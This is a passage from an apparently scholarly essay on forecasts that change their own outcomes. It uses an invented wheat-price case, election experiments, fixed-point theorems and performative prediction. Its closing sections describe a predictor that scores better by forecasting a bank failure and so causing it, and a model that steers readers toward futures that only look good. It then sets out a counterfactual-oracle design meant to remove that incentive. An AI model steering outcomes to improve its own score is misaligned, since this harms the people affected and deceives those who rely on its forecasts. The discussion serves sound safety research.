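One of them is Harel's own variation on the wheat example. The chief economist of the ministry of agriculture controls the price of wheat and correctly predicts how much the growers will supply at that price. The growers think the price is too low but can't persuade anyone, because there is never a shortage. So they deliberately grow less than the economist predicted, at some cost to themselves. The shortage discredits the economist and may lead the minister to raise the price. Harel suggests that real firms under price controls may do the same,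 though he concedes that this would be hard to verify because they would hide it.

These growers are responding to the content of the prediction, since they have to know the figure to miss it. But Harel's definition also requires them to believe the prediction, and they can hardly believe that supply will match the forecast while they are arranging for it not to. At most they believe a conditional forecast, that supply would match if they behaved as usual. Counting this as belief in the prediction would let the definition cover them, and it fits the ordinary growers too. Someone who gives up wheat because of a forecast of 160 only needs to believe that the price would fall that far if most people kept planting.

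People can also act on a forecast because they expect others to believe it. A depositor who knows that the bank is sound may still withdraw her money if she expects others to believe a forecast that it will fail. Something similar may explain the finding that economics students contribute less to shared goods. As Lowe reports, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton suggest that economics training strengthens the belief that self-interested behaviour is common, appropriate and desirable. A student who did not want to be selfish might then contribute less because she expected everyone else to. However, Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton acknowledge that none of the studies they rely on tested whether the effect works through such beliefs.

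Something similar could happen with a tool that professionals share. In the 1970s options traders took up the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options. As Ortmann recounts, the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo argued that its use helped bring market prices closer to the formula's for a while. Even a trader who thought the formula crude could have had good reason to use it if everyone on the other side of the trade was using it.

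A forecast can also affect its own truth without anyone believing it. In 1956 Grünbaum gave the example of a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions, so that the missile changes course and hits. He asked how this differed in principle from the case of the wheat growers. Buck replied that the missile acts on orders, not beliefs. Harel thinks Grünbaum and Buck were using different definitions and so could not really disagree. The distinction between orders and beliefs matters less to someone who wants to know whether a forecast will come true. If a law raises payments to wheat growers whenever the official price forecast falls below 170, publishing a forecast of 160 will raise the payments even if every official doubts it.

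A forecast usually changes behaviour because people believe it, so a survey of belief is a reasonable place to begin. It will miss saboteurs, people who respond to what others do, and rules that take the forecast as an input. To find these, the forecaster has to ask who will use the forecast and what for.

### Experiments on voters and on advice

Elections provide some of the best evidence on how people respond to published forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes studied forecasts that give a candidate's probability of winning instead of an expected share of the vote. In a two-way race, a candidate with an expected share of 52 percent and a standard error of 2 points has about an 84 percent probability of winning. In their experiments, these probabilities made people more certain about who would win, and many participants confused the probability with the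 vote share. In a game where participants paid to vote for their side and earned money if it won, they voted less when they saw lopsided probabilities.

Westwood and his co-authors argued that such coverage affects the leading candidate more. If so, a forecast of victory would slightly reduce its own chance of coming true, the reverse of Kopec's imaginary election, in which the broadcast brought out 18 new voters for the predicted winner. But a game played for small sums differs greatly from an election, where many people vote out of duty or habit. The researchers also found that Americans who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted, but this is a correlation based on self-reports.

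Gerber, Hoffman, Morgan and colleagues found contrary evidence in a field experiment before the 2010 elections for state governors in the United States. They showed some voters a poll suggesting a close race and others a poll suggesting a comfortable one. The voters changed their beliefs about how close the race was, but this did not affect whether they voted (*One in a Million*, 2020). A much larger follow-up in 2014 also found little relationship between these beliefs and turnout. The experiments used polls, not win probabilities, so they don't refute Westwood's group directly. They do show that people can hear a forecast and believe it, at least partly, without acting differently. If the same holds for other voters, estimates of how many people believe a forecast put an upper limit on how many will act on that belief, and the actual number may be far lower.

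Studies of when people rely on a machine's forecast have produced results that seem to conflict. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to stake their earnings on either a statistical model or a human forecaster, after letting some of them watch the model make forecasts. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people moved their own estimates further towards advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters, however, gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did.

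The two results are compatible if people begin with some trust in a machine and lose it quickly when they see it fail. A new forecasting system would then have the most influence before it has a track record. Both studies are older than today's language models, whose fluent explanations of their forecasts may change how quickly people forgive an error.

### Signs that people have heard a forecast but don't believe it

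Asking people whether they believe a forecast is cheap, but they may answer politely. What they do is better evidence. In the wheat case the economist could look for these signs:

- Growers can repeat the figure of 160, but their seed orders are the same as last year's. This is suggestive only, because a grower who believes the forecast may have no better crop to plant.
- Growers turn down a contract to sell the coming harvest at 175. Someone who really expected 160 would normally take it, so this is stronger evidence than the seed orders.
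- Growers and their co-operative go on paying for other forecasts and make their plans from those.
- In conversation they ask who paid for the forecast, or bring up last year's mistake, and show no interest in what a price of 160 would mean for them.
- They start to act only when somebody else repeats the figure, such as a neighbour or a bank. They had heard the economist but were waiting for a source they trusted.

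The economist should look at the contracts before the seed orders. A grower can sign a contract in an afternoon, but switching crops may require new machinery. If growers accept 175 and still plant wheat, they probably believe the forecast but can't afford to switch.

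## Whether the people who react can change the outcome

In the invented wheat case, 30 percent of the growers hear the forecast of 160 a tonne and believe it. Each of these growers moves a fifth of their wheat land to another crop. If all growers farm the same amount of land, the national wheat harvest shrinks by 6 percent. Each 1 percent off the harvest adds 4 to the price, so the price rises by 24, from 160 to 184.

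The growers could have believed the forecast completely and still left the price at 160. They might have had no reason to plant less, or no other crop that would grow on their land. They might already have sown the wheat, or other growers might have planted more and made up the difference. Besides knowing who believes the forecast, a forecaster therefore needs to find out whether those people have a motive and the means to act differently, whether they have time to act before the forecast resolves, and whether their actions add up or cancel out.

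### Motive, means, time and the sum of the reactions

Stenner's doctoral thesis, *Paradox, Prediction and Self-Vitiating Hypotheses* (1963), gives an example that passes all four tests. The American National Safety Council forecasts at least 400 road deaths over a holiday. People who believe the forecast want to avoid being killed. They can stay at home or drive more carefully, they hear the forecast before they set out, and each careful driver slightly lowers the expected total. Stenner thinks it plausible that such forecasts often reduce deaths, but he gives no figures. He suspects that the forecasters hope for this effect.

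Stenner explains motive using the philosopher Ernest Nagel's idea of a goal-directed system. Such a system tends to keep a certain state, and when one part drifts too far, other parts change and bring the system back. On Stenner's account, the most important self-defeating forecasts are those that would, if true, push at least one of the people who receive them out of a state they are trying to keep. The growers are trying to keep their income above their costs, and a price of 160 threatens that. Suppose the government guarantees them 200 a tonne whatever the market price. They can believe the forecast, and they have the land and the time to grow something else, but they have no motive to switch, so the market price falls to 160 as forecast.

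People also have several goals at once. A tenant might want to give up wheat because of the forecast but have a lease that requires her to grow it, and she would rather lose some income than the farm. Stenner says we would need to know how she ranks her goals to predict what she will do, and he admits that nobody has a theory that supplies such rankings for people in general. For a single group of growers, the economist can ask them, or look at what they did the last time the price fell.

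People who react to an eclipse forecast have no means of changing the outcome. A film crew with an expensive outdoor scene to shoot on the afternoon of a solar eclipse would have a good motive for preventing it, and astronomers may have given them years of notice. But nobody can move the moon, so the forecast influences only when the crew films.

The logician John Venn used a similar example in 1889, writing that nobody supposes publishing the *Nautical Almanac*, which lists the future positions of the planets, affects their paths, whereas a published prediction about people gives them "a new motive". Stenner replied that rockets and nuclear weapons had made the claim about planets doubtful. In his example, cobalt bombs explode near Mars in a pattern that spells out a sentence describing its orbit, and the explosions push the planet off course, so writing the forecast makes it false. Stenner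 later sets such cases aside as far-fetched because nobody with a goal receives the forecast. But he was right that people's means of changing an outcome depend on the technology of the day. In 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably shortened its orbit around a larger one, though nobody can yet do the same to Mars.

An exit poll released just as the last polling station closes comes too late to change the vote. Viewers may believe it and wish they had voted differently, but they could have done so only if they had seen it a few hours earlier. Stenner describes an American case in which the forecast came too late for only some of the voters. On election night in 1960, NBC and CBS used computers to work out the odds. Within minutes of receiving the first returns, the computers put the odds of a Kennedy landslide at 700 to 1, where they stayed for almost an hour after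 the polls had closed in the East. The western polls stayed open three hours longer than the eastern ones. There was no landslide, and Kennedy won the popular vote very narrowly.

Stenner finds it plausible that the forecast worked against itself, but admits that he has no empirical evidence. An obvious rival explanation is that the early returns came from places that favoured Kennedy. It is also hard to say which way western voters would have reacted. Some Kennedy supporters might have stayed at home because they thought he had already won, and some Nixon supporters because they thought Nixon had already lost. If the broadcasts had kept 50,000 of each at home, 100,000 people would have acted on the forecast without changing Kennedy's lead.

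Reactions that cancel in this way are easy to overlook because each one, taken alone, looks like evidence that the forecast had an influence. Reactions from opposing groups can also add up, as in an example from the philosopher Alan Gewirth that Stenner recounts. Social scientists predict that the stronger of two nations will win a war. Its people lose interest in the war effort, the people of the weaker nation become more determined, and the weaker nation wins. Both reactions made the stronger nation less likely to win, even though the two peoples wanted opposite outcomes. If the prediction had made the stronger nation's people more determined too, the two reactions might have nearly cancelled.

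In the wheat case, only the 70 percent of growers who did not hear or did not believe the forecast could cancel its effect. If they learn that others are giving up wheat, they may expect a higher price and plant more. To make up for a 6 percent loss in the total, they would have to plant nearly 9 percent more than they had intended. That is a large increase, but it is possible if they rent the fields that the others have stopped using for wheat.

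### Multiplying the conditions

The invented price can now be written as a single calculation. The rise in the price is

400 × (share who hear) × (share of hearers who believe) × (share of believers who act) × (share of their wheat land they take out of wheat)

The factor of 400 is there because each 1 percent off the harvest adds 4 to the price. The share of believers who act accounts for whether they have the motive, the means and the time to act. With the original figures, the result is 400 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 24. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

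| Change to the invented case | Growers who cut their planting | Fall in the harvest | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% | 184 |
| Only 10% hear the forecast | 5% | 1% | 164 |
| Half of the believers cannot grow anything else | 15% | 3% | 172 |
| The forecast comes after sowing, and believers can plough in only 5% of their wheat | 30% | 1.5% | 166 |
| Other growers plant more and make up two thirds of the loss | 30% | 2% | 168 |
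| A guaranteed price removes the motive | 0% | 0% | 160 |

If only 10 percent of growers hear the forecast and half of them believe it, as before, the price is 164. The forecast comes true under the rule "within 10 of 160", although 5 percent of growers changed their plans because of it. Halving any one of the shares halves the effect on the price, and if any share is zero, there is no effect. A forecaster should therefore start with the condition that is quickest to check. Finding out whether growers have already sown their wheat takes a minute, while a good survey of their beliefs could take weeks.

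The shares can be multiplied only if each is a share of the people who passed the previous test. Suppose 70 percent of the believers would gain by switching and 70 percent could afford to. If the two are independent, 49 percent of the believers will switch, the price will be about 172, and the forecast will fail under the rule "within 10 of 160". But growers in debt may be both the most eager to switch and the least able to pay for new machinery. The share of believers who both want to switch and can afford to could be as low as 40 percent, in which case the price stays just under 170 and the forecast comes true. The economist could not tell which case applies from the two 70 percent figures alone.

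A zero also removes the effect of only one group. If no grower sees the forecast, the growers' reaction is zero, but the minister with the confidential memo may still act on it. The forecaster has to do the multiplication for each group that could act, then add the results, with a minus sign for any group that pushes the outcome the other way.

The calculation also assumes that the outcome changes in proportion to the reaction. This is close enough to true for harvests and prices over a small range, but not for bank failures. Suppose a bank can pay out a quarter of its deposits in a week and every customer has the same amount in it. It survives if 20 percent of them ask for their money that week and closes if 30 percent do. Halving the audience of a rumour could therefore save the bank or make no difference to whether it fails. Depositors are also more likely to withdraw as others do, so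 the economist's method of estimating each share once and multiplying would probably give too low a figure.

### Weak, strong and vicious reactions

Harel asks two further questions about people whose reaction makes a forecast false. Could anyone have predicted the reaction? And were they trying to make the forecast false? His answers give three kinds of reaction:

- A *weak* reaction is predictable, and the agents have some other aim. Growers who plant less to protect their income react weakly, in this sense, even if all of them do it.
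- A *strong* reaction is unpredictable, and again the agents have some other aim. The engineer who invents a way to stop the asteroid wants to save the Earth and does not care about the physicist's record.
- A *vicious* reaction aims to make the forecast false, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

When people react only weakly to a forecast, the forecaster has more to work out. Harel adopts an argument that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made in 1954. An economist who can correctly predict the wheat price in private must already know how growers form their expectations and act on them. That knowledge is enough to work out what growers will do after reading the forecast.

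An economist can make accurate private forecasts year after year by extending the trend in acreage, without considering what growers believe. That method would not reveal how growers would respond if the forecast were published. Even an economist who knows exactly how they would respond still has to find a figure that remains correct after they have read it.

A strong reaction is a more serious problem because the forecaster cannot predict it. Harel argues that no data available before the invention could have led anyone to conclude that it would happen. He quotes the economist Bruno Frey, who says that innovative reactions are unpredictable by definition "because they would otherwise have already been used". But Frey overlooks ideas that people have not used simply because they have not yet needed them. An engineer might have sketched the device ten years earlier and left it in a drawer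 because no asteroid was coming, and someone who knew about the sketch could have predicted its use.

Harel concedes that people also invent things when nobody has published a forecast, so creativity is a problem for every kind of prediction. But he claims that a forecast can prompt inventions that would otherwise have been very unlikely. This seems right, and it complicates the test of means. The physicist correctly found that no existing technology could stop the asteroid, but the forecast then gave people a reason to develop some that could. A finding that nobody can change the outcome is therefore reliable for next month's eclipse, but less reliable for anything that a determined person might learn to prevent before the forecast resolves.

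Harel concludes that a correct public prediction is never possible when the reaction is strong. If he means that the forecaster cannot calculate one, this follows from his definition. But the forecaster can still estimate the chance that somebody will think of a response, without knowing what it will be. That chance depends heavily on the time available. Harel's asteroid is 100 days away, which leaves little time to invent, build and launch a device, and a physicist might reasonably have put the chance of success at one in a thousand. If the asteroid were 100 years away, the physicist should add "unless somebody stops it" to any forecast of a collision.

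Harel's proof for the vicious reaction uses a game with two players and two moves. The scientist publishes a prediction of some quantity, and the agent reads it and then sets the quantity. The scientist scores 1 and the agent 0 if the quantity matches the prediction, and the scores are reversed if it does not. The agent therefore always does better by choosing a number different from the prediction. This means the prediction fails in every *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which is an outcome in which each player makes the best available choice at each point in the game.

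Grunberg and Modigliani had already compared this situation to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first, but they thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and his main example is the deliberate shortage under price controls. Shortages often follow such controls, as they did with Hungary's recent caps on food prices, though he admits that other explanations are possible. This is weak evidence for vicious reactions, because a low enough price makes the goods unprofitable to supply. Firms that cut back for that reason would do so even if nobody had forecast anything.

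The proof also assumes that the agent can set the quantity to any value. In practice, people who want to embarrass a forecaster can change the outcome only by a limited amount. Suppose that growers under a price control could hold back at most 6 percent of their usual supply. They can falsify a forecast of exactly the usual amount, but not a forecast of between 90 and 100 percent of it. A forecaster with a hostile audience can therefore publish a range wide enough to cover any outcome the audience can bring about. A wider range is less informative, however, and may be of little use to a baker planning how much flour to order.

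### The dispute over machines and natural science

Philosophers have cared about who can react to a prediction partly because of what the answer implies about the sciences. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, report that critics of the unity of science, the view that all the sciences form a single whole, have often argued that social research interferes with its subject in a way that physical research does not. Merton made the related claim that predictions shape their own outcomes only in human affairs.

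Grünbaum attacked Merton's claim with the example of a missile that a computer redirects after predicting that it will miss. He stressed that every phase of the missile's operation follows physical principles, and that these same principles allow the computer's prediction to cause its own failure.

Buck objected that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs. Grünbaum replied in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* that he had been arguing against Merton, not against Buck's definition, which did not exist in 1956. Buck ended the exchange by remarking that they seemed to be "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other".

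Buck's distinction between following an order and acting on a belief is real, but a small change in the missile's design is enough to move it from one to the other, or nearly. In Grünbaum's description, the computer works out a new course and sends it to the missile. If the computer instead sent only the prediction, "you will miss by 40 metres to the left", and the missile worked out its own correction, the missile would be using the content of the prediction to reach its target, much as a grower uses the forecast to protect an income. The missile would hit in either case, and an observer on the ground could not tell which design had been used. Whether the second missile has a belief depends on what counts as a belief.

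Stenner was willing to say that mechanical devices can have beliefs. He adapts a definition from the philosopher Henry Leonard, by which believing a statement means being disposed to act as though it were true, and mechanical devices can have such dispositions. Stenner admits that this may strain ordinary speech. The strain may be considerable, since a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast would count as believing that there is a fire.

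He supports the point with an example of Nagel's. A radar finds an aircraft, a computer calculates where an anti-aircraft gun should point, and a transmitter sends the result to the gun. The calculation is correct, but the transmitted signals disturb the gun or the target, and the shot misses. The prediction fails because it was transmitted, although no person reacted to it. But the example is less like the wheat case than it first appears, because the gun did not react to the content of the prediction either. Any signal of the same strength might have had the same effect, whereas Grünbaum's missile changes course because the computer predicted a miss. If the computer had predicted a hit, it would have sent no correction.

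Romanos's definition doesn't depend on this difference, so both the gun and the missile seem to qualify under it. Vetterling pointed out in 1976 that Buck's own conditions require social actors. Buck's definition therefore excludes machines, whatever the example.

Harel agrees with her about Buck, and tries to end the dispute by separating two claims that the earlier debate had confused. The first is that reflexive predictions occur only in the human and social sciences. He rejects this because the asteroid forecast comes from physics and extinction forecasts come from zoology. The second is that reflexive effects occur only where humans are involved. Harel thinks this is true in fact but false in principle, since robots, rational aliens, non-human animals or advanced artificial intelligence could also act on beliefs to reach their goals.

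Animals are an odd inclusion on this list. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards, and when one monkey gives it, the others run up into the trees, where the leopard is less likely to catch them. Harel could reply that an alarm call is not a prediction deduced from a theory, but the monkeys would still look much like agents who believe a warning and act on it.

He is more careful about artificial intelligence. Philosophers disagree over whether such systems have agency, he notes, and he leaves the question to future research. In 1963 Stenner expected physicists to worry more about self-defeating predictions as they used computers and "electronic brains" more. The question now has some practical importance because AI models learn from forecasts about AI.

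The four questions about agents apply to machines with little change. Instead of a motive, a machine has a goal or a rule that takes the forecast as input. It also needs some way to affect the outcome, as the missile has through its steering. It usually has enough time, since it can react in a fraction of a second. If many copies of one program read the same forecast, their reactions are more likely to add up than those of growers who all farm differently. A machine with a fixed program reacts weakly in Harel's sense, because a forecaster who can read the program can work out what the machine will do. A machine that learns, or searches for its own way to reach a goal, may respond in a way its builders did not foresee, and the forecaster is then closer to the position of the physicist with the asteroid.

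## Which forecast to publish when the audience will react

In the invented wheat case, publishing a forecast of 160 led to a price of 184. A forecast of 184 would also have been wrong, because growers who expected that price would have planted more wheat than growers who expected 160, and the price would have ended up below 184. To find a figure that stays correct after publication, the economist has to know how growers would respond to any figure the bulletin might give.

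Say that believers cut their wheat planting by 0.5 percent for each unit by which the forecast falls short of last year's 200, and plant as usual if it is 200 or more. The other figures stay as they were, with 30 percent of the growers believing the forecast and each 1 percent off the harvest adding 4 to the price. A forecast F of up to 200 therefore leads to a price of

160 + 0.6 × (200 − F)

The *reaction function* gives the actual outcome for each forecast the economist might publish. A forecast of 184 leads to an outcome of 169.6, and one of 190 leads to 166. Only 175 is a *self-consistent forecast*, meaning that it comes true after the audience has reacted to it.

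Under the rule "within 10 of the forecast", 175 is also self-fulfilling. If the economist had kept it private, the price would have been 160 and the forecast would have been false. Growers plant less wheat in response to either 160 or 175, so whether a forecast defeats or fulfils itself can depend on the figure as well as on the direction in which people react. The economist has some room for error, since any published forecast between 169 and 181 comes true under this rule.

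### Republishing the last outcome

An economist who does not know the reaction function could publish 160 in the first year and then, each year, forecast the previous year's price. If nothing else changes, the prices will be 184, 169.6, 178.2, 173.1 and so on. Each miss is 0.6 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle at 175.

If every grower hears the forecast and believes it, the factor of 0.6 becomes 2, and the self-consistent forecast is about 186.7. Each miss is then twice the size of the one before. An economist who starts at 186, less than 1 away from the right figure, gets prices of 188, 184, 192, 176 and 208. A forecast of 208 gives growers no reason to cut back, so the price falls to 160 and then alternates between 240 and 160.

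Buck thought a correct public forecast is possible provided a series of adjusted forecasts like this one converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that this was a tempting misunderstanding of their theorem. For example, in the wheat case with a factor of 2, a forecast of 186.7 would come true on the first attempt, although republishing the last price never reaches it.

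But to publish 186.7 straight away, the economist has to know the whole reaction function, including how many growers will believe the bulletin. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that each level of belief has its own correct forecast, and that forecasters might never find out which one applies. In the wheat case, a moderate mistake does little harm. If 40 percent of the growers hear and believe the forecast but the economist thinks only 30 percent will, she publishes 175 and the price turns out to be 180. If she ignored the reaction and published 160, the price would be 192.

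### Why a self-consistent forecast often exists

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. If the forecaster corrects for the public's reaction, the public will react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him with a theorem in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon published a version for elections the same year.

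By the theorem, at least one self-consistent forecast exists if the quantity has finite lower and upper bounds and the reaction function is continuous between them. Continuity means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

For a single quantity, the proof needs only a graph, which Simon used. The horizontal axis shows the forecast, the vertical axis shows the outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The reaction curve shows the outcome that follows each forecast. Suppose the price of wheat can't go below 0 or above 400. If the economist forecasts 0, the price can't be lower than the forecast, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. If the economist forecasts 400, the price can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve without gaps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. For several quantities,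 the proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

Simon was interested in bandwagon effects, in which voters move towards the predicted winner, and underdog effects, in which they move away. In a hypothetical election, a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If she gains half a point for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50, a forecast of 52 produces 53, and the self-consistent forecast, which matches the result it produces, is 54. If she loses half a point instead, it is about 51.3. Each forecast would be correct in its own case, but a pollster who published the forecast of 54 would give her two points that she would not otherwise have had.

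The proofs influenced economics more than forecasting. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces John Muth's 1961 theory of rational expectations back to them. In that theory, people's expectations match, on average, the economic model's own predictions. Modigliani and Simon were both critical of it.

### When the conditions fail

Critics accept the mathematics but dispute its conditions, mostly continuity. Harel collects the main objections, one of which is that votes come in whole numbers. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be 0, 10, 20 percent and so on, so the reaction function can change only in jumps. Suppose five of the ten always vote for her, four always vote against her, and the last supports her only if the forecast gives her 50 percent or less. Any forecast up to 50 then produces 60, and any higher forecast produces 50, so no forecast comes true.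 But in an electorate of ten million, one voter changes the share by only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Some forecast will therefore be accurate enough for any practical purpose, unless many voters change sides at the same figure.

A more practical objection is that people round forecasts. Voters respond to any forecast that rounds to 43 percent, such as 42.8752, as if it were 43. If the invented growers round to the nearest 10, a forecast of 174 leads to a price of 178 and one of 176 leads to 172. No forecast comes exactly true, though the best one misses by only about 3.

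Thresholds can do more damage. The sociologist Richard Henshel gave the example of shops that charge $39.99 because sales drop suddenly at $40. Wheat planting could also drop suddenly if all the believers break even at the same price. If they cut their planting by a fifth when the forecast is below 172, and otherwise plant as usual, the price will be 184 in the first case and 160 in the second. Every forecast then misses by at least 12.

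With the threshold in another place, a self-consistent forecast could exist despite the jump. If the believers cut back only when the forecast is below 150, a forecast of 160 comes true because nobody reacts to it. The theorem still does not apply, because the function is not continuous, but continuity is a sufficient condition for a self-consistent forecast rather than a necessary one.

| How the growers react (invented) | Self-consistent forecast | Smallest possible miss |
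|---|---|---|
| Smoothly, 30% hear and believe | 175 | 0 |
| Smoothly, everyone hears and believes | 186.7 | 0 |
| Smoothly, but they round the forecast to the nearest 10 | none | 3 |
| All believers cut back below 172 | none | 12 |
| All believers cut back below 150 | 160 | 0 |

The last objection concerns reactions that nobody can predict, such as the engineer's device for stopping the asteroid. Harel treats the reaction function as undefinable in such cases. The asteroid example also shows that both answers to a yes-or-no forecast can turn out false. If the physicist announces a collision, the engineer prevents it, and if the physicist announces a miss, nobody builds the device and the asteroid hits. A probability might do better. If people's efforts grow steadily with the announced risk, some figure, perhaps 30 percent, will lead to just enough effort to leave the risk at that figure.

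Economists have disagreed about how often a correct public forecast exists. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) argued that at least one exists for most self-defeating predictions. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Either way, the forecaster still has to ask in each case whether many people would change course at the same figure, and whether that figure is close to the forecast.

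### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers met this problem in models that affect the people they describe. A bank might train a model on past borrowers and use it to set interest rates, which then affect who repays. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general form. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model. The *distribution map* D(θ) gives the probability distribution of the data that arises once people use that model. It is a reaction function that returns a probability distribution over outcomes instead of one price.

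Let L(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D. Two definitions then describe a good model:

- θ is *performatively stable* if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(θ)) for every other model φ.
- θ is *performatively optimal* if L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(φ, D(φ)) for every other model φ.

A model θ is stable if no other model better fits the data that θ produced. It is optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. A bank can check stability from its records, but to check optimality it also needs to know what would have happened under the models it did not use.

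Stability is attractive in practice because, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, it ends a "cat-and-mouse game" in which the developer keeps updating a model because the last update changed the data. Republishing last year's wheat price is a simple version of this cycle, which ends at 175.

A stable forecast can still be the worst one available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the announced probability if the announcement is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. Announcing 30 percent makes the true chance 31, and announcing 80 makes it 79. No single announcement is correct, but a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50 and 50.1 is correct on average. Those announcements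 lead to chances of 51 and 49.1, so the average announcement and the average chance are both 50.05.

This forecaster is almost perfectly honest and accurate by the usual tests, but the forecasts contain almost no information because the event happens about half the time. Their average squared error is about 0.25, where 0 is perfect. If the forecaster had announced 0 percent every time, the event would have happened once in a hundred times, and the error would have been 0.01. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) had already found in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that methods that look for stable models can end up at the model with the largest error.

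Perdomo's main result is more encouraging. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a correct forecast exists under their conditions, but gave no efficient way to find it. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can find one by trial and error without knowing the reaction function, which need not be continuous as long as the outcomes are bounded. In each round of his example method, the forecaster picks a figure at which past errors, weighted towards similar cases and similar forecasts, cancel out. After many rounds, the forecaster makes each new forecast using a rule picked at random from the earlier rounds. On average the forecasts match the outcomes, overall and within groups chosen in advance, and the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

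Dropping the continuity assumption matters because real institutions use thresholds. Perdomo's example is a school whose counsellors give extra help to pupils when their predicted chance of success is below a cutoff. Earlier methods excluded such cases.

The guarantee is about averages, so a single reader may get little from it. In the wheat case with the threshold at 172, an economist could toss a coin each year to choose between forecasting just under 172 and forecasting 172. The price would be 184 in half of the years and 160 in the others. Over many years the forecasts and the prices would both average about 172, but every forecast would miss by about 12. The method also needs many observations while the reaction stays the same. A school system with thousands of pupils might provide enough, but yearly wheat forecasts would take decades, and in that time growers could notice the coin toss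 and react differently.

Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes predicting an outcome accurately from steering it in a desired direction. A doctor who predicts heart disease hopes that treatment will prove the prediction wrong. Perdomo notes that developers can reward a model for good outcomes instead of accurate predictions, but this can conflict with honesty. For example, an economist who wanted high wheat prices could announce 120, and the price would rise to 208.

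The review also mentions *performative power*, a measure introduced by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. It is roughly the largest average change a company could cause in the people its system affects by choosing among the models available to it. An economist who may only publish figures between 160 and 200 can move the wheat price by at most 24. A forecaster with little performative power has little to gain by steering the outcome and may as well aim for accuracy.

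Another review, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), extends the idea beyond reflexive forecasts to people who change as little as possible about themselves to get a different decision from a model. A loan applicant who closes a credit card to improve her score changes the data the model uses, but she may be no more likely to repay.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

Growers have less reason to give up wheat when others do, so their reaction function slopes downwards and can meet the diagonal only once. In a bank run, the reaction function slopes upwards and may meet the diagonal more than once. Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect from others, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers" for people who do the same, such as depositors in a run.

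Suppose a bank fails if 30 percent of its customers withdraw their money in a week. If a newspaper forecasts that fewer than 10 percent will withdraw, 3 percent do. If it forecasts 10 percent or more, 60 percent do. Forecasts of 3 percent and 60 percent would both come true, but the bank would survive only the first. In Palacio-Vera's model, when everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even if a correct private one is not. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. When there are enough hermits, the main obstacle is the difficulty of making a correct private forecast.

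An automatic predictor's choice between the two forecasts depends on how its developers reward it. If it only republishes the last outcome, the result depends on its first forecast. A first forecast of 5 leads to 3, and a first forecast of 12 leads to 60. A predictor that accounts for its own influence and is rewarded for smaller errors will choose the forecast that makes the outcome more certain. Suppose the bank has a 10 percent chance of failing after a reassuring forecast and a 99 percent chance after a forecast of failure. If the predictor states these probabilities, its average squared error is 0.09 in the first case and about 0.01 in the second. It therefore scores much better by forecasting failure, which makes the bank almost certain to fail even if no one intended that.

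*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises this worry about AI systems, using the example of a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. If it predicted a decline, traders might sell and cause the decline. Readers could refuse to act on a forecast that would lead to a bad outcome, but the paper describes two weaknesses in that safeguard. The model would have an incentive to look for futures that only seem good to the people reading about them. And people may bring about an outcome that is bad for everyone if acting on the forecast is in each person's own interest, as it is for depositors in a bank run.

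### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, proposed a design that removes the reward for steering. He calls it a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. It works as follows:

1. The predictor gives its answer without knowing whether anybody will read it.
2. A random draw decides whether to seal the answer, say one time in ten.
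3. If the answer is sealed, nobody reads it until the outcome is known, and the developers then score it for accuracy.
4. If the answer is not sealed, people read it and use it, but the predictor's score does not depend on the outcome.

The predictor's score depends only on how accurate its forecast is when nobody has read it, so it gains nothing from changing people's behaviour. For the invented bank, it would forecast 3 percent, because customers who see no forecast have no reason to run. That forecast also remains true when it is published.

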